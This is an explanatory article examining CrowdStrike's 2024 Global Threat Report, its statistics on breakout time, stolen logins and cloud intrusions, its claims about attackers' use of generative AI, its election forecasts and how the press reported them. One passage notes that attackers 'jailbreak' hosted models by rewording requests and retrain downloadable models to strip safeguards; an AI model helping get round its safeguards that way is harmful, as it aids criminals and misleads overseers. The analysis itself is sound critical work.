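# Adam Meyers and the CrowdStrike 2024 Global Threat Report on generative AI and elections

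## The February 2024 report and what it found about break-ins during 2023

Every year CrowdStrike, an American computer security company, publishes a Global Threat Report on the break-ins and attackers it tracked during the previous calendar year. The tenth edition, the *2024 Global Threat Report*, appeared on 21 February 2024 and covers 2023. Its main findings are that criminal intruders spread through their victims' networks faster than in 2022, and that intruders of all kinds relied more on stolen login details and access to cloud services to disguise their activity. One chapter is about the year ahead and covers generative AI (software that produces text, code, images, audio or video on request) and the 2024 elections. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's Counter Adversary Operations team, presented the findings to journalists.

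### The company, the authors and the data

CrowdStrike began in 2011 and has its headquarters in Austin, Texas. It sells cybersecurity protection by subscription under the brand name Falcon. The product has 27 modules, according to CrowdStrike's *Form 10-K* (2024), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. The analyst firm NAND Research (2024) put the number of customers at 29,000, excluding smaller ones that buy through partners. Each customer installs a small program, the sensor, on its laptops, servers and cloud machines. The sensors send records of activity to CrowdStrike, which processes trillions of these events a week.

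CrowdStrike formed Counter Adversary Operations in August 2023 by merging its intelligence analysts, who study attackers, with Falcon OverWatch, a team that searches customers' systems around the clock for intruders the automated defences have missed. Meyers signed the foreword to that month's threat hunting report, *Nowhere to Hide* (2023), as senior vice president of intelligence. His team wrote the 2024 report, which lists no individual authors, and the chief executive, George Kurtz, signed its foreword.

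Most of the evidence on how intruders behave comes from sensors and hunters. Some of the detailed cases come from the company's incident responders, whom organisations hire after a break-in. Analysts also watch criminal marketplaces and the "leak sites" where extortion gangs name their victims.

Companies that don't use CrowdStrike are mostly missing from this evidence unless they are named on a leak site or in a criminal's advertisement. Many firewalls, remote-access gateways and outdated machines cannot run CrowdStrike's sensor, and the company acknowledges that intruders had shifted towards such equipment for that reason. CrowdStrike placed 61% of interactive intrusions, in which a person types commands on the victim's systems, in North America. Without knowing where its customers are, a reader can't tell whether attackers prefer North America or CrowdStrike has more sensors there.

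CrowdStrike's earlier threat hunting report, *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), defines an intrusion as any malicious hands-on activity that its OverWatch team finds, whether or not the attacker achieved anything.

CrowdStrike gives each group it tracks a name ending in an animal. For state-linked groups, the animal indicates the country: BEAR for Russia, PANDA for China, KITTEN for Iran and CHOLLIMA (a winged horse of Korean legend) for North Korea. Criminal groups are called SPIDER wherever their members live, and politically motivated hackers are called JACKAL. CrowdStrike added 34 names in 2023, including its first for an Egyptian group, bringing the total to 232. Naming a group involves judging who was responsible, which the team often cannot do. OverWatch could not attribute 38% of the interactive intrusions it found in the year to June 2022.

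CrowdStrike sells much of what the report recommends. The report ends by advising readers to protect identities, buy a cloud protection platform, consolidate security tools, replace older log-analysis systems and train staff. The passage on log analysis recommends a Falcon product by name, and five pages of product and service descriptions follow. In a blog post on the day of publication, CrowdStrike (2024) announced three new products from Meyers's team alongside the findings. In the press release from CrowdStrike (2024), Meyers also urged organisations to adopt "a platform-approach". Some of the analysis also promotes the company's products. The introduction lists CrowdStrike's own new products among the greatest reasons attackers turned to stealth, without offering evidence. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but the people who chose which numbers to print had a commercial reason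 to prefer alarming ones.

### Breakout time

CrowdStrike's lead figure was breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another in the same network. It matters because the first machine is rarely the one the intruder wants. It may belong to an employee who fell for a deceptive email, while the valuable data are elsewhere. While the intruder is confined to that machine, a defender can largely end the incident by disconnecting it. Param Singh, the vice president in charge of OverWatch, said in Dark Reading's *Attacker Breakout Time Shrinks Again, Underscoring Need for Automation* (2023) that attackers spread so that they can come back after defenders have quarantined the machine they started from. He said it was "game over" if they reach the server that controls logins for the whole network.

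Criminal intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first computer they compromised to another, down from 84 minutes in 2022. The fastest took 2 minutes and 7 seconds. CrowdStrike has long advised security teams to detect a threat within one minute, understand it within ten and respond within sixty, a rule that VentureBeat repeated in its coverage of the previous year's edition. A team that used the full hour would finish two minutes before the average intruder moved on. In the fastest case, the team would still be trying to understand the threat when the intruder moved on.

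The 22-minute fall is a 26% decrease. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker Breakout Time Falls to Just One Hour* (2024) reported it as 35%, apparently by dividing the 22 minutes by the new average instead of the old one.

In other coverage, both CRN's *5 Big Things To Know From CrowdStrike’s 2024 Threat Report* (2024) and VentureBeat (2024) gave the 2022 average as 79 minutes, but CrowdStrike's *2023 Global Threat Report* (2023) put it at 84. The 79-minute figure comes from CrowdStrike's August 2023 threat hunting report, which covers July 2022 to June 2023. CRN's figure for the previous record, seven minutes, matches the same report. CrowdStrike's press release for the August report (CrowdStrike, 2023) was also imprecise about the dates, describing a fall from 84 minutes in 2022 to 79 "in 2023" although only half of the period was in 2023.

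| CrowdStrike publication | Period covered | Average criminal breakout time | Fastest case given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat hunting report, 2022 | July 2021 to June 2022 | 84 minutes | none |
| Global Threat Report, 2023 (summary) | January to December 2022 | 84 minutes | none |
| Threat hunting report, 2023 | July 2022 to June 2023 | 79 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Global Threat Report, 2024 | January to December 2023 | 62 minutes | 2 minutes 7 seconds |

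The overlapping periods allow some inferences that CrowdStrike did not draw. If seven minutes was the fastest case up to the end of June 2023, the new record must have been set in the second half of that year. The 79-minute and 62-minute averages both include the first half of 2023, so the difference between them must come from the second halves of 2022 and 2023. If every half-year contributed the same number of measured cases, the average for July to December 2023 was 34 minutes below the average for July to December 2022. Such a large drop may be real, or a few unusually slow cases from late 2022 may have raised the earlier average.

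The 84-minute baseline is a little doubtful as well, because CrowdStrike published the same figure for the year to June 2022 and for calendar 2022. The two periods share six months, and the averages may have coincided. But CrowdStrike seems to have moved at least one other statistic in the 2024 report from one period to another. The August 2023 report gives a 583% rise in Kerberoasting, a way of stealing encrypted login tickets inside Windows networks, for the year to June 2023, and the 2024 report gives the same figure for "2023". A time series of these numbers could therefore have some of the dates wrong.

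The average breakout time also leaves out useful information. In 2022 the OverWatch team explained that it averaged only those intrusions "where breakout time could be derived", which excludes intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine. The team also reported that in 30% of the measured criminal cases the attacker moved to another machine in under half an hour, which is a better guide to a defender's chances than the mean. The 2024 edition doesn't give a similar breakdown, the median or the number of cases.

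Meyers described breakout time too broadly when he told CRN that an attacker could take two minutes to go "from no access, to inside and moving laterally". Breakout time starts only once the intruder controls a machine. It excludes the time spent getting in, which can be much longer, as the report's worked example shows.

### One intrusion, minute by minute

The example is a timeline of a real criminal attack on a customer. The intruder spent 39 minutes guessing passwords until one worked, then logged in as a legitimate user. Thirty-one seconds later, the first file was on the machine. Within about three minutes, the intruder had added more tools for exploring the system and ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. The customer had switched off a setting that would have quarantined the files on arrival. When the intruder tried to run one of the exploration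 tools, the sensor blocked it. The intruder then checked which security product was running and gave up without launching the ransomware. CrowdStrike's hunters took the machine off the network and reset the password.

Next to the timeline, CrowdStrike wrote that "more than 88% of the attack time" was spent breaking in and gaining access. The figure appears to rest on this one case, although the executive summary applies it to "a typical attack". If the intruder was inside for the 4 minutes and 38 seconds marked on the timeline, the 39 minutes of guessing made up about 89% of the total. CrowdStrike gives no other basis for the number.

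CrowdStrike's press release also stated the 31-second figure as a general result, in the same item as the average breakout time. In the full report, the figure comes from one intruder's timeline and is followed by a looser remark that attackers need only "seconds" to put their tools in place. A single case cannot show what is typical, and this intrusion failed before the intruder reached a second machine.

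It does illustrate an argument the team makes well. If guessing a password takes 39 minutes and everything after it takes five, the intruder can save the most time by starting with a password that already works.

### Logging in instead of breaking in

In what CrowdStrike calls an identity-based attack, the intruder steals login details, or tricks someone into handing them over, and enters as a legitimate user. Besides passwords, intruders went after the digital keys that programs use to talk to each other, the cookies that keep a browser signed in, and the one-time codes that many organisations require as a second proof of identity. To a monitoring system, such a session looks at first like an employee logging in.

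The criminal group SCATTERED SPIDER used the telephone for many of its break-ins. Its members called the help desks of target organisations and persuaded support staff to reset an employee's password or second login factor. They also targeted employees directly with deceptive calls and text messages. They favoured people in security and IT jobs, probably because those employees' accounts have the widest access and contain documents explaining how the rest of the network is set up. The group began using ransomware in April 2023. Before then, it had made its money by stealing data and cryptocurrency and hijacking phone numbers.

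COZY BEAR, one of the Russian groups, used a similar deception over Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat program. From at least late May 2023, it messaged people whose Microsoft accounts it wanted to enter. Once someone accepted the chat, the intruder claimed that the person's security settings had changed and asked for a login code to confirm them. Neither group needed a software flaw, which is why a second login factor, the standard advice for a decade, did not stop them. CrowdStrike therefore recommends a phishing-resistant second factor and staff training.

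The most widely repeated figure was that 75% of attacks in 2023 were "malware-free", up from 71% in 2022. The full report gives this as a share of detections, the alerts that CrowdStrike's systems raise, but the executive summary and the blog post give it as a share of attacks "to gain initial access". These are different quantities, since one attack can set off many alerts or none, and an alert can come at any stage. The share of detections is the safer reading, because CrowdStrike first published the 71% for 2022 as a share "of all detections". On that reading, the share was still rising but more slowly, by eleven points in 2020, eleven in 2021, nine in 2022 and four in 2023. Not all malware-free attacks are identity-based, since the term also covers intruders who exploit a flaw in a server and then use the tools already installed there.

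Interactive intrusions rose by 60% in 2023, and by 73% in the second half of the year compared with the second half of 2022. Part of that growth may come from CrowdStrike having more machines to watch, which the team did not adjust for. CrowdStrike (2024) reported that its annual recurring revenue grew by 34%, to $3.44 billion, in the year to January 2024. If its coverage had grown at the same rate, intrusions per unit of coverage would have risen by about 19%. Revenue probably exaggerates the growth in coverage, since the company also sells extra modules to existing customers, so the true figure should lie between 19% and 60%.

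Access brokers are criminals who get into organisations and sell that access to others. CrowdStrike counted 2,992 of their advertisements in 2023, about 20% more than the year before, when there were a little over 2,500. Growth was far slower than in 2022, when advertisements rose by 112%. Access could cost as little as a few hundred dollars. Monthly totals ranged from 89 to 450, so comparing a different twelve months could give a very different result. In August 2023, for example, CrowdStrike announced a rise of 147%. The number of advertisements also doesn't measure sales, since a broker may post the same access twice or offer access that no longer works.

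### The cloud figures

Intrusions into cloud environments, the rented computers and online services on which organisations increasingly run their business, rose by 75% in 2023. CrowdStrike calls an intrusion "cloud-conscious" if the attacker knows that the victim's systems are in the cloud and abuses features particular to it, and "cloud-agnostic" if the attacker either has not noticed or does not use those features. Cloud-conscious cases rose by 110% and cloud-agnostic cases by 60%.

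Meyers told CRN that the first kind worried him because an intruder who controls the cloud side can create new user accounts there. The intruder can then return through those accounts even after defenders remove the intruder's tools from an office computer. Many organisations also had separate teams for office machines and the cloud, and attackers had learned to exploit the gap between them.

The three growth rates are enough to recover something that the team left out, namely how large the cloud-conscious share was. Call that share in 2022 *s*. If the two kinds together make up all cloud intrusions, then

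2.10*s* + 1.60(1 − *s*) = 1.75,

which gives *s* = 0.30. For every 100 cloud intrusions in 2022, about 30 were cloud-conscious and 70 were not. In 2023 the 30 became 63 and the 70 became 112, out of a new total of 175. The cloud-conscious share therefore rose from about 30% to about 36%, give or take a point or two for rounding in the published rates. That is a more modest picture than "up 110%" suggests. Nearly two thirds of cloud intrusions in 2023 still involved attackers who made no special use of the cloud, and of the 75 additional cases 42 were of this plainer sort.

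The CrowdStrike 2024 Global Threat Report states that SCATTERED SPIDER "predominantly drove" the increase in cloud-conscious activity and accounted for 29% of total cases. If that means 29% of the cloud-conscious cases, as the context suggests, the group was behind about 18 of the 63. Cases rose by 33, so SCATTERED SPIDER would explain only about 55% of the increase even if it had carried out no such attacks in 2022, and CrowdStrike had already described it as active that year. The group may well have been the largest single contributor, but others accounted for the rest of the increase, quite possibly more than half.

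Criminals accounted for 84% of the cloud-conscious intrusions that the team could attribute, and state-linked groups for the other 16%. The team did not disclose how many it could not attribute. If the unattributed share was close to the 38% that OverWatch reported for interactive intrusions in 2022, the cases firmly tied to criminals would be about half of the total. State spies have more reason than extortionists to hide who they are, so the unattributed cases may divide differently.

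The report gives its cloud figures only as percentages, without case counts. It gives totals for broker advertisements (2,992) and leak-site posts naming victims (4,615, up 76%), which analysts collect from criminal sites, but not for intrusions among CrowdStrike's own customers. A rise of 110% could mean that 20 cases became 42 or that 2,000 became 4,200. If there were only 42 cases, a single busy group could account for the whole rise, and the next year might reverse it. Without the totals and the number of customers with cloud systems in each year, readers also cannot work out how likely a given organisation was to suffer such an attack, or whether that likelihood rose. Customers were moving more of their work to the cloud during the same months, which would have caused some increase on its own.

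## What the report and Meyers said about generative AI and the 2024 elections

In its outlook for the year ahead, CrowdStrike expected attackers to use generative AI in two ways. It could help with intrusions, mainly by writing scripts and other code. It could also make deception more efficient and effective, from emails that trick a single employee to information operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shape what a population believes.

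The discussion opens with the sweeping claim that generative AI "has massively democratized computing to improve adversary operations". In the next sentence, the team wrote only that AI "potentially" lowers the entry barrier for less sophisticated attackers. But at the bottom of the same page, it wrote that throughout 2023 it had "rarely observed" generative AI helping anyone prepare or carry out an intrusion. Kurtz also hedged in his foreword, writing that AI "has the potential" to make advanced attacks easier for people with little skill.

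These statements are hard to reconcile. If AI had massively improved attackers' operations, a company that processes trillions of events a week should have found more than rare traces of it. The team said its view was probably incomplete because it had few observations, AI-written code does not always carry marks of its origin, and attackers may hide their use of AI. "Rarely observed" therefore doesn't mean "rarely happened". But the team's explanation doesn't support the word "massively" either, because analysts who could not see most of the use could not say how large it was.

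CrowdStrike's *2024 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2024) repeats the "massively democratized" sentence word for word. It leaves out the caveat about visibility and the evidence against the claim, which is that the observations were rare.

### Traces of AI in two intrusions

The evidence on intrusions consists of two cases. In February 2023 CrowdStrike's incident responders worked on a ransomware attack by the criminal group INDRIK SPIDER, which had stolen login details from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft cloud service for storing passwords and keys. The responders found in the logs that the intruders had visited ChatGPT while using Azure's control page. The intruders had also used Google and Bing and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for ways to extract the login details. CrowdStrike concluded that the group was probably new to the cloud and was using generative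 AI to fill the gaps in its knowledge.

There is good evidence that the intruders visited ChatGPT, but not of what they got from it. The team published none of the intruders' questions or ChatGPT's answers, and wrote only that the intruders were "presumably" trying to find their way around Azure. They were also using two search engines and GitHub at the time, and may well have found the method there. Showing that ChatGPT mattered would require some evidence that the theft would have failed or taken longer without it.

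The other case dates from the second half of 2023. SCATTERED SPIDER, a group known for phoning help desks, had broken into a North American financial company and used a script to download an identifier for every user in the company's Microsoft login system. With these identifiers and a backdoor it had installed, the group could log in as any of those users. The script repeated a pattern of one comment, the command, and a new line. The analysts thought this resembled the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of generative AI that produces text and code. They gave ChatGPT as an example, said the pattern matched Llama 2 70B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, and concluded that the group had "likely relied on an LLM".

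A layout proves little unless one knows how often people write that way too. Plenty of them do, because programming tutorials commonly put a comment above each command. Suppose, purely for illustration, that language models wrote 10% of the scripts intruders used that year and that 80% of model-written scripts have this layout. If 5% of the scripts written by people have it as well, the probability that a model wrote this one is

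(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64.

If 30% of human scripts have it, the probability drops to 0.23. "Likely" would therefore be wrong at that rate, though it would be right if only 5% of human scripts had it. CrowdStrike did not publish a rate for human scripts or for models. A comparison with scripts that SCATTERED SPIDER used in 2022, before such tools were common, would have helped.

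In a later article, CrowdStrike dated one of its "earliest confirmed instances of LLM-generated malicious content" to March 2024, when criminals used AI-written emails to spread a program that records keystrokes. This suggests the company did not regard the 2023 script as firmly confirmed, though the team may have had more evidence than it published.

SCATTERED SPIDER was already inside the network when the script ran, even if a model did write it. Meyers described this kind of use to CRN, such as asking for a script to extract user identities from a Microsoft cloud system. He said his team had not seen attackers use AI "in malware code writing or exploit development". CrowdStrike's marketing made stronger claims. The download page for CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2024) credits generative AI with helping groups like SCATTERED SPIDER "break in faster", although the report contains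 no such case. CrowdStrike also advertised a briefing by Meyers in which viewers would learn how AI "is helping adversaries level up".

### The claim about unskilled attackers

Both intrusions were the work of skilled attackers. INDRIK SPIDER was an established ransomware gang, and CrowdStrike called SCATTERED SPIDER's work in the cloud "sophisticated". Evidence that AI lowers the barrier to entry would have to involve people who could not carry out an attack until they had a model's help. CrowdStrike's team did not link the emergence of any of the year's new groups to AI. A week before the report came out, Microsoft and OpenAI had disclosed that state-linked hackers were using OpenAI's models, but those hackers were also experienced.

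INDRIK SPIDER comes closest to being a novice helped by AI, because it was new to the cloud, though experienced in crime. Its case fits the narrower claim that AI helps experienced criminals move into technical areas they don't know. That may worry defenders more than a wave of novices would, because an experienced gang already knows how to turn access into money.

CrowdStrike may also have been badly placed to see novices. If a sensor immediately blocked a beginner's AI-written malware, the company's hunters might never have seen the attempt. CrowdStrike (2025) later described low-skilled attackers using AI to write scripts and develop malware, but in February 2024 the claim was a prediction without a supporting case.

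One finding in the report counts against it. During 2023, criminals tried to develop their own AI models, which would have spared users from coaxing a mainstream model into helping them. According to CrowdStrike, these attempts "frequently amounted to scams" with poor output, and many soon disappeared. The cost of training a language model deterred attackers, and Meyers told CRN that none were buying enough processors to do it. Unskilled attackers would presumably gain the most from a ready-made criminal tool, but those who tried to buy one in 2023 were quite likely to be cheated.

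The team expected attackers who used publicly available models to need continual "jailbreaking", which means wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. It applied this expectation to both hosted services and downloadable models. That is reasonable for a service such as ChatGPT, whose owner can block users and close loopholes, but less convincing for a downloadable model such as Llama 2, because people who run a model on their own machines can retrain it to drop the safeguards.

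### AI in information operations

Since mid-2021, CrowdStrike had been reporting on "alleged research interest" by Russia, China and Iran in deepfakes, which are deceptive images, audio and video made with AI. Its 2024 report gave two examples from 2023 of groups using generative AI for persuasion. A Chinese information operation that probably relied on AI-generated images "gained authentic engagement" on several large social media platforms throughout September. A group of hacktivists, who hack for a political cause, tried to build a spam tool with generative AI to spread messages in favour of Azerbaijan.

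The Chinese case is the stronger of the two because authentic engagement means that real people responded, not only the operators' own accounts. However, the team did not identify the platforms or count the responses, and people can share or comment on a picture without changing their minds. The team reported only an attempt in the case of the spam tool. This case would have been the chapter's best support for the lower-barrier claim if the team had reported that the hacktivists had little technical skill and that the tool worked.

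CrowdStrike may have had these two examples in mind when it wrote in its press release that "nation-state actors and hacktivists" were experimenting with AI to "democratize attacks and lower the barrier of entry". The description is odd because neither example was an intrusion, and a government the size of China's did not need a lower barrier. It also leaves out criminals, who were involved in the two intrusions that showed possible signs of AI.

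The only election example came from Taiwan, which voted on 13 January 2024. CrowdStrike wrote that Chinese actors had used AI-generated content in social media campaigns against presidential candidates, without citing a source or adding "likely". Meyers (2024) was more guarded in a statement for a Dutch security publication, writing that China-linked actors were accused of manipulating videos of the candidates two days before the vote. He wrote that, according to Taiwanese media, these actors had possibly made and spread a large amount of AI-altered material about President Tsai Ing-wen and the candidate Lai Ching-te. Anonymous officials had blamed China because the material contained synthetic voices and AI-generated presenters. Such tools were available to almost anyone by then, so their use is weak evidence of who made the videos.

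### The ladder of election threats

CrowdStrike counted 55 countries holding national elections in 2024, with more than 42% of the world's population between them. It ranked the ways of interfering in an election by how directly they affect the vote.

The most direct and least frequent form of election interference is intrusion into the machines and software that record, count and transmit votes. An intruder might disable them or try to alter the totals unnoticed. Attacks on other government systems, such as voter registration databases and websites with practical information for voters, are less direct. Some intruders leak the data. Hacktivists have usually preferred to deface the websites or flood them with traffic until they stop working. Attackers also target candidates, parties, donors and advocacy groups, often through "hack-and-leak" operations, which publish stolen files to discredit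 the victim.

The least direct method of election interference is spreading false or misleading information to voters before, during and after the vote. It is also "almost certainly the most common" and typically the hardest to prevent. Some operations undermine confidence in the result or attack a candidate's character, while others try to make the government behind them look good. In discussing elections, CrowdStrike linked AI only to this method and did not suggest that AI would help anyone change a vote count.

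The chapter's one historical example is from late October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. Iranian operators sent American voters threatening emails in the name of a far-right group, telling them which candidate to vote for. They also circulated a video that falsely claimed to show people overseas fabricating ballots. The operators could make people worry about voting systems without accessing one. CrowdStrike's *Cybersecurity and Election Security Resource Center* links to an article whose headline reports that three of the targeted states had found no evidence of breaches. CrowdStrike did not mention any use of AI in the operation. AI might have made the emails and video cheaper to produce, but the case is evidence that a government can run such an operation without it.

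CrowdStrike also named two conditions that would help information operations in 2024. Social media companies had changed their content moderation policies or cut the staff who enforced them, and political polarisation would make people more susceptible, especially to messages that confirmed a low opinion of their opponents. On polarisation, CrowdStrike cited an *American Political Science Review* article about why people share political fake news on Twitter, which is a different question from whether it persuades them. If propaganda mostly reaches people who already agree with it, it may harden their views or affect whether they vote, but it will seldom change which candidate they support.

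### What "likely" meant

The forecasts use the terms "likely", "highly likely" and "almost certainly", which come from government intelligence work. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* that analysts should choose language that gives the reader their "exact judgment". The current American rule is *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It assigns 55–80% to "likely", 80–95% to "very likely" and 95–99% to "almost certain". "Highly likely" is not one of its terms, but the non-profit Center for Internet Security notes in *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* that analysts often swap "very" for "high".

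Lee observed in *Structuring Cyber Threat Intelligence Assessments* that private companies have borrowed the vocabulary, but they have not always borrowed the numbers. In *On Conveying Doubt*, Olney of Talos, Cisco's research group, set "likely" at 35–69% and "highly likely" at above 70%, so a "likely" event could have less than an even chance of happening. CrowdStrike did not define its terms in the report, so the percentages below are only what its words would mean on the US government scale, with "highly" read as "very".

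| Forecast for 2024 | CrowdStrike's wording | US government scale |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI is used for cyber activities | likely | 55–80% |
| Adversaries use AI tools in information operations against elections | highly likely | 80–95% |
| Partisans use generative AI to make disinformation for their own circles | likely | 55–80% |
| Russia and Iran run information operations against the US and the EU | likely | 55–80% |
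| China does so against elections in its region, such as those in Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia | likely | 55–80% |
| Russia does so against elections in Belarus, Lithuania, Finland and Georgia | almost certainly | 95–99% |
| India and Pakistan run significant operations against each other | highly likely | 80–95% |

In the press release, CrowdStrike called disinformation by China, Russia and Iran "highly likely". That is a stronger claim than the report made about China and Iran, and about Russia's operations against the US and the EU.

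Intelligence analysts also separate likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. CrowdStrike gave confidence ratings elsewhere in the report, such as "moderate" for its forecast of more North Korean attacks through software suppliers, but none for AI or the elections. It came closest when it said it was "difficult to confidently gauge" how likely attackers were to use AI in their operations.

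Some of the report's forecasts were almost certain to come true. If INDRIK SPIDER did use ChatGPT to navigate Azure in 2023, it was more than "likely" that someone would do something similar in 2024. The forecast about AI and elections needed only one case, and if the Taiwanese example is sound, it had already come true when the report appeared on 21 February. Several countries had also voted by then, Taiwan and Finland in January and Pakistan and Indonesia in February.

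AI-made propaganda can change an election result only if people see it and believe it, and enough of them then vote differently or stay at home. The team had evidence that operators were producing such material and, in the Chinese campaign of September 2023, that real people had responded to it. It had no evidence for the later steps, and it did not forecast that AI would decide an election. Lai won in Taiwan. The team's boldest claim in the chapter was that AI's development will "undoubtedly" make its misuse more potent, particularly in information operations and for less digitally literate audiences, but it offered no measurement to support this.

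### What Meyers told journalists

Meyers was bolder when he talked about elections. On the day of publication, he told TIME that the use of generative AI against them could be a "huge factor" (Bergengruen, 2024, *Hackers Could Use ChatGPT to Target 2024 Elections*). He was describing a possibility, but "huge factor" is a judgment about importance, which his team had avoided in writing. He also said, without hedging, that "this is going to get worse throughout the course of the year". In the article, the remark follows a passage on AI-written comments in hackers' scripts, so "this" may refer to hacking with AI more than to election propaganda.

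Meyers added that AI would "democratize the ability to do high-quality disinformation campaigns" if state-linked groups kept getting better at using it. CRN published the same quotation on the same day, but there he was talking about Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video tool, which was not yet on the market, and his condition was that it worked reliably. CRN's version makes more sense, because a cheap and reliable video generator would give small groups an ability that only well-funded ones had before, whereas governments getting better at using AI would not. In both versions, "high-quality" goes beyond the report, which does not assess the quality of the AI-made propaganda of 2023.

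The Dutch statement is closer to the report. In it Meyers cited a January 2024 robocall to New Hampshire voters that imitated President Biden's voice, and a fake recording in which the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss buying votes. (Meyers dated the recording to the week he was writing, but it had circulated before Slovakia's September 2023 election.) He concluded from these examples that generative AI would probably play a considerable role in making misleading content about the 2024 elections. That claim is about how people would produce propaganda, and it leaves open whether the propaganda would work. His colleague Shawn Henry, CrowdStrike's chief security officer, had gone much further on MSNBC on 31 December 2023, in a segment that the company lists under the title "Generative A.I. is going to change the face of the 2024 election".

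## How the press received the report

General news outlets led with AI and elections, which took up six of the report's pages. The trade press, whose readers work in network security, led with stolen logins, the cloud and the speed of intrusions. Most outlets for US government readers led with foreign interference. CrowdStrike's press release included material for all three groups, with a headline about fast intrusions and the cloud and a subheading about elections and AI.

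TIME's headline, "Hackers Could Use ChatGPT to Target 2024 Elections", went further than what CrowdStrike had written. The report's pages on AI and elections mention ChatGPT only in connection with the two intrusions of 2023, neither of which involved an election. Landi (2024) made a similar claim for the British news agency PA in *Generative AI and elections are key focus for hackers in 2024*. The Independent published his story, and the Irish Examiner ran it under the same headline. CrowdStrike called AI and the elections "two potential disruption drivers", a much weaker phrase than "key focus".

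In the trade press, VentureBeat listed five alarming threats, starting with identity attacks and ending with AI. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike warns of surge in adversaries using stolen credentials* (2024) led with stolen logins, while Security Magazine's *Average breakout time for intrusive activity is 62 minutes* (2024) and Infosecurity Magazine led with breakout time.

Among the outlets for government readers, Nextgov's *Russian information operations to likely increase in 2024 amid global election activity* (2024) opened with Kremlin-backed propaganda, and MeriTalk (2024) opened with AI-driven attacks and election integrity. Government Technology's *Global Cyber Threat Report Spotlights Cloud Abuse, Cyber Extortion* was the exception, and it also explained that some intruders seemed unaware they had reached a cloud system.

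CrowdStrike had been talking to journalists about these subjects for two months. Its election security page lists eight interviews and articles featuring company executives between 14 December 2023 and 12 February 2024, in outlets from CBS to the Jakarta Globe. Two recent events also made the warning easier to believe.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI disclosures

On 14 February 2024, a week before CrowdStrike published its report, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* named five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. Two of the groups were Chinese, one was Russian, one Iranian and one North Korean. OpenAI closed the groups' accounts.

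Most of the hackers' requests were routine. The Russian group, a military intelligence unit that CrowdStrike calls FANCY BEAR, asked about satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked up experts on North Korea and drafted text probably meant for deceptive emails. The Iranian group used a model to write such emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. One of the Chinese groups asked for help with code that might have been malicious, and the model refused.

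Microsoft and OpenAI had better evidence than CrowdStrike because they could examine what the hackers had asked for. CrowdStrike had inferred AI use from a browsing log and the layout of a script. But the two companies' disclosures also suggested that AI had only a small effect. Microsoft had not identified "significant attacks" using the models it monitored, or any particularly novel techniques. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious work beyond what other public tools could do. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and neither company could monitor models that people ran on their own machines. None of the uses the companies described was election propaganda.

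Bajak's (2024) Associated Press article, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, covered the disclosures under a headline about "offensive cyberattacks", which made the findings sound more dramatic than they were. A week later, Landi wrote that AI was likely to help "less capable hackers" and that OpenAI had "confirmed" this was happening. OpenAI had not confirmed this, because the groups it reported on were state-backed, and such groups are among the most capable hackers.

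Bergengruen handled the disclosures better in TIME. She described what two of the groups had done and included Microsoft's statement about the lack of significant attacks. But she also wrote that CrowdStrike's report had found hackers linked to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran testing AI. CrowdStrike's AI chapter contains no North Korean case, and Microsoft named the same four countries in its disclosure, so she may have mixed up the two companies' findings.

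### The fake Biden call

The other event was a robocall that New Hampshire voters received on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. In the recording, what sounded like President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed a number belonging to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. According to the *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) from the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, a call-monitoring service estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. By 6 February investigators had traced them to a Texas company but had not announced who, if anyone, had hired it.

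On 25 February, a few days after CrowdStrike's report, Steve Kramer said he had commissioned the fake Biden robocall, according to Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024). Kramer was a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips. He told Ramer that he had acted alone to warn the public about AI (*The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, 2024). He had paid a New Orleans magician $150 for the recording and spent about $500 in all.

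The call is better evidence that AI lowers the barrier to entry than anything in CrowdStrike's chapter. A card magician had produced a passable imitation of the president for the price of a restaurant meal, although a good human impressionist might have managed it too, and Kramer had decades of campaign experience. The call is poor evidence about hackers or foreign governments, because Kramer was neither and nobody broke into anything. Nobody established how many voters stayed at home because of it. Kramer pointed out that Biden had won easily as a write-in candidate, but Biden could still have lost votes because of the call.

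Nextgov used the call to support CrowdStrike's warning. It described fears that AI would help hackers breach election systems or run propaganda campaigns, then wrote that US voters "got a taste of this last month". It correctly linked the call to Texas, but because the article was about Russia, readers could easily have mistaken a domestic stunt for foreign interference. Neither Landi nor Bergengruen mentioned the call, though TIME illustrated Bergengruen's article with a photograph from the New Hampshire primary.

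A jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges in June 2025. His lawyers had argued, among other things, that the message never named Biden and that the national party had not sanctioned the primary. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Kramer also faced a $6 million fine from the Federal Communications Commission, which he told the Associated Press he would not pay. The League of Women Voters also sued Kramer. He never appeared in court, and a federal judge barred him from running similar deceptive robocalls.

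### How the wording changed

| Subject | CrowdStrike's full report | Press coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier to entry | AI "can also potentially lower" it | Landi: AI "was helping" to lower it |
| Who can attack | AI may help "less sophisticated threat actors" | Bergengruen: hackers' experiments are "enabling a wider range of actors" to attack |
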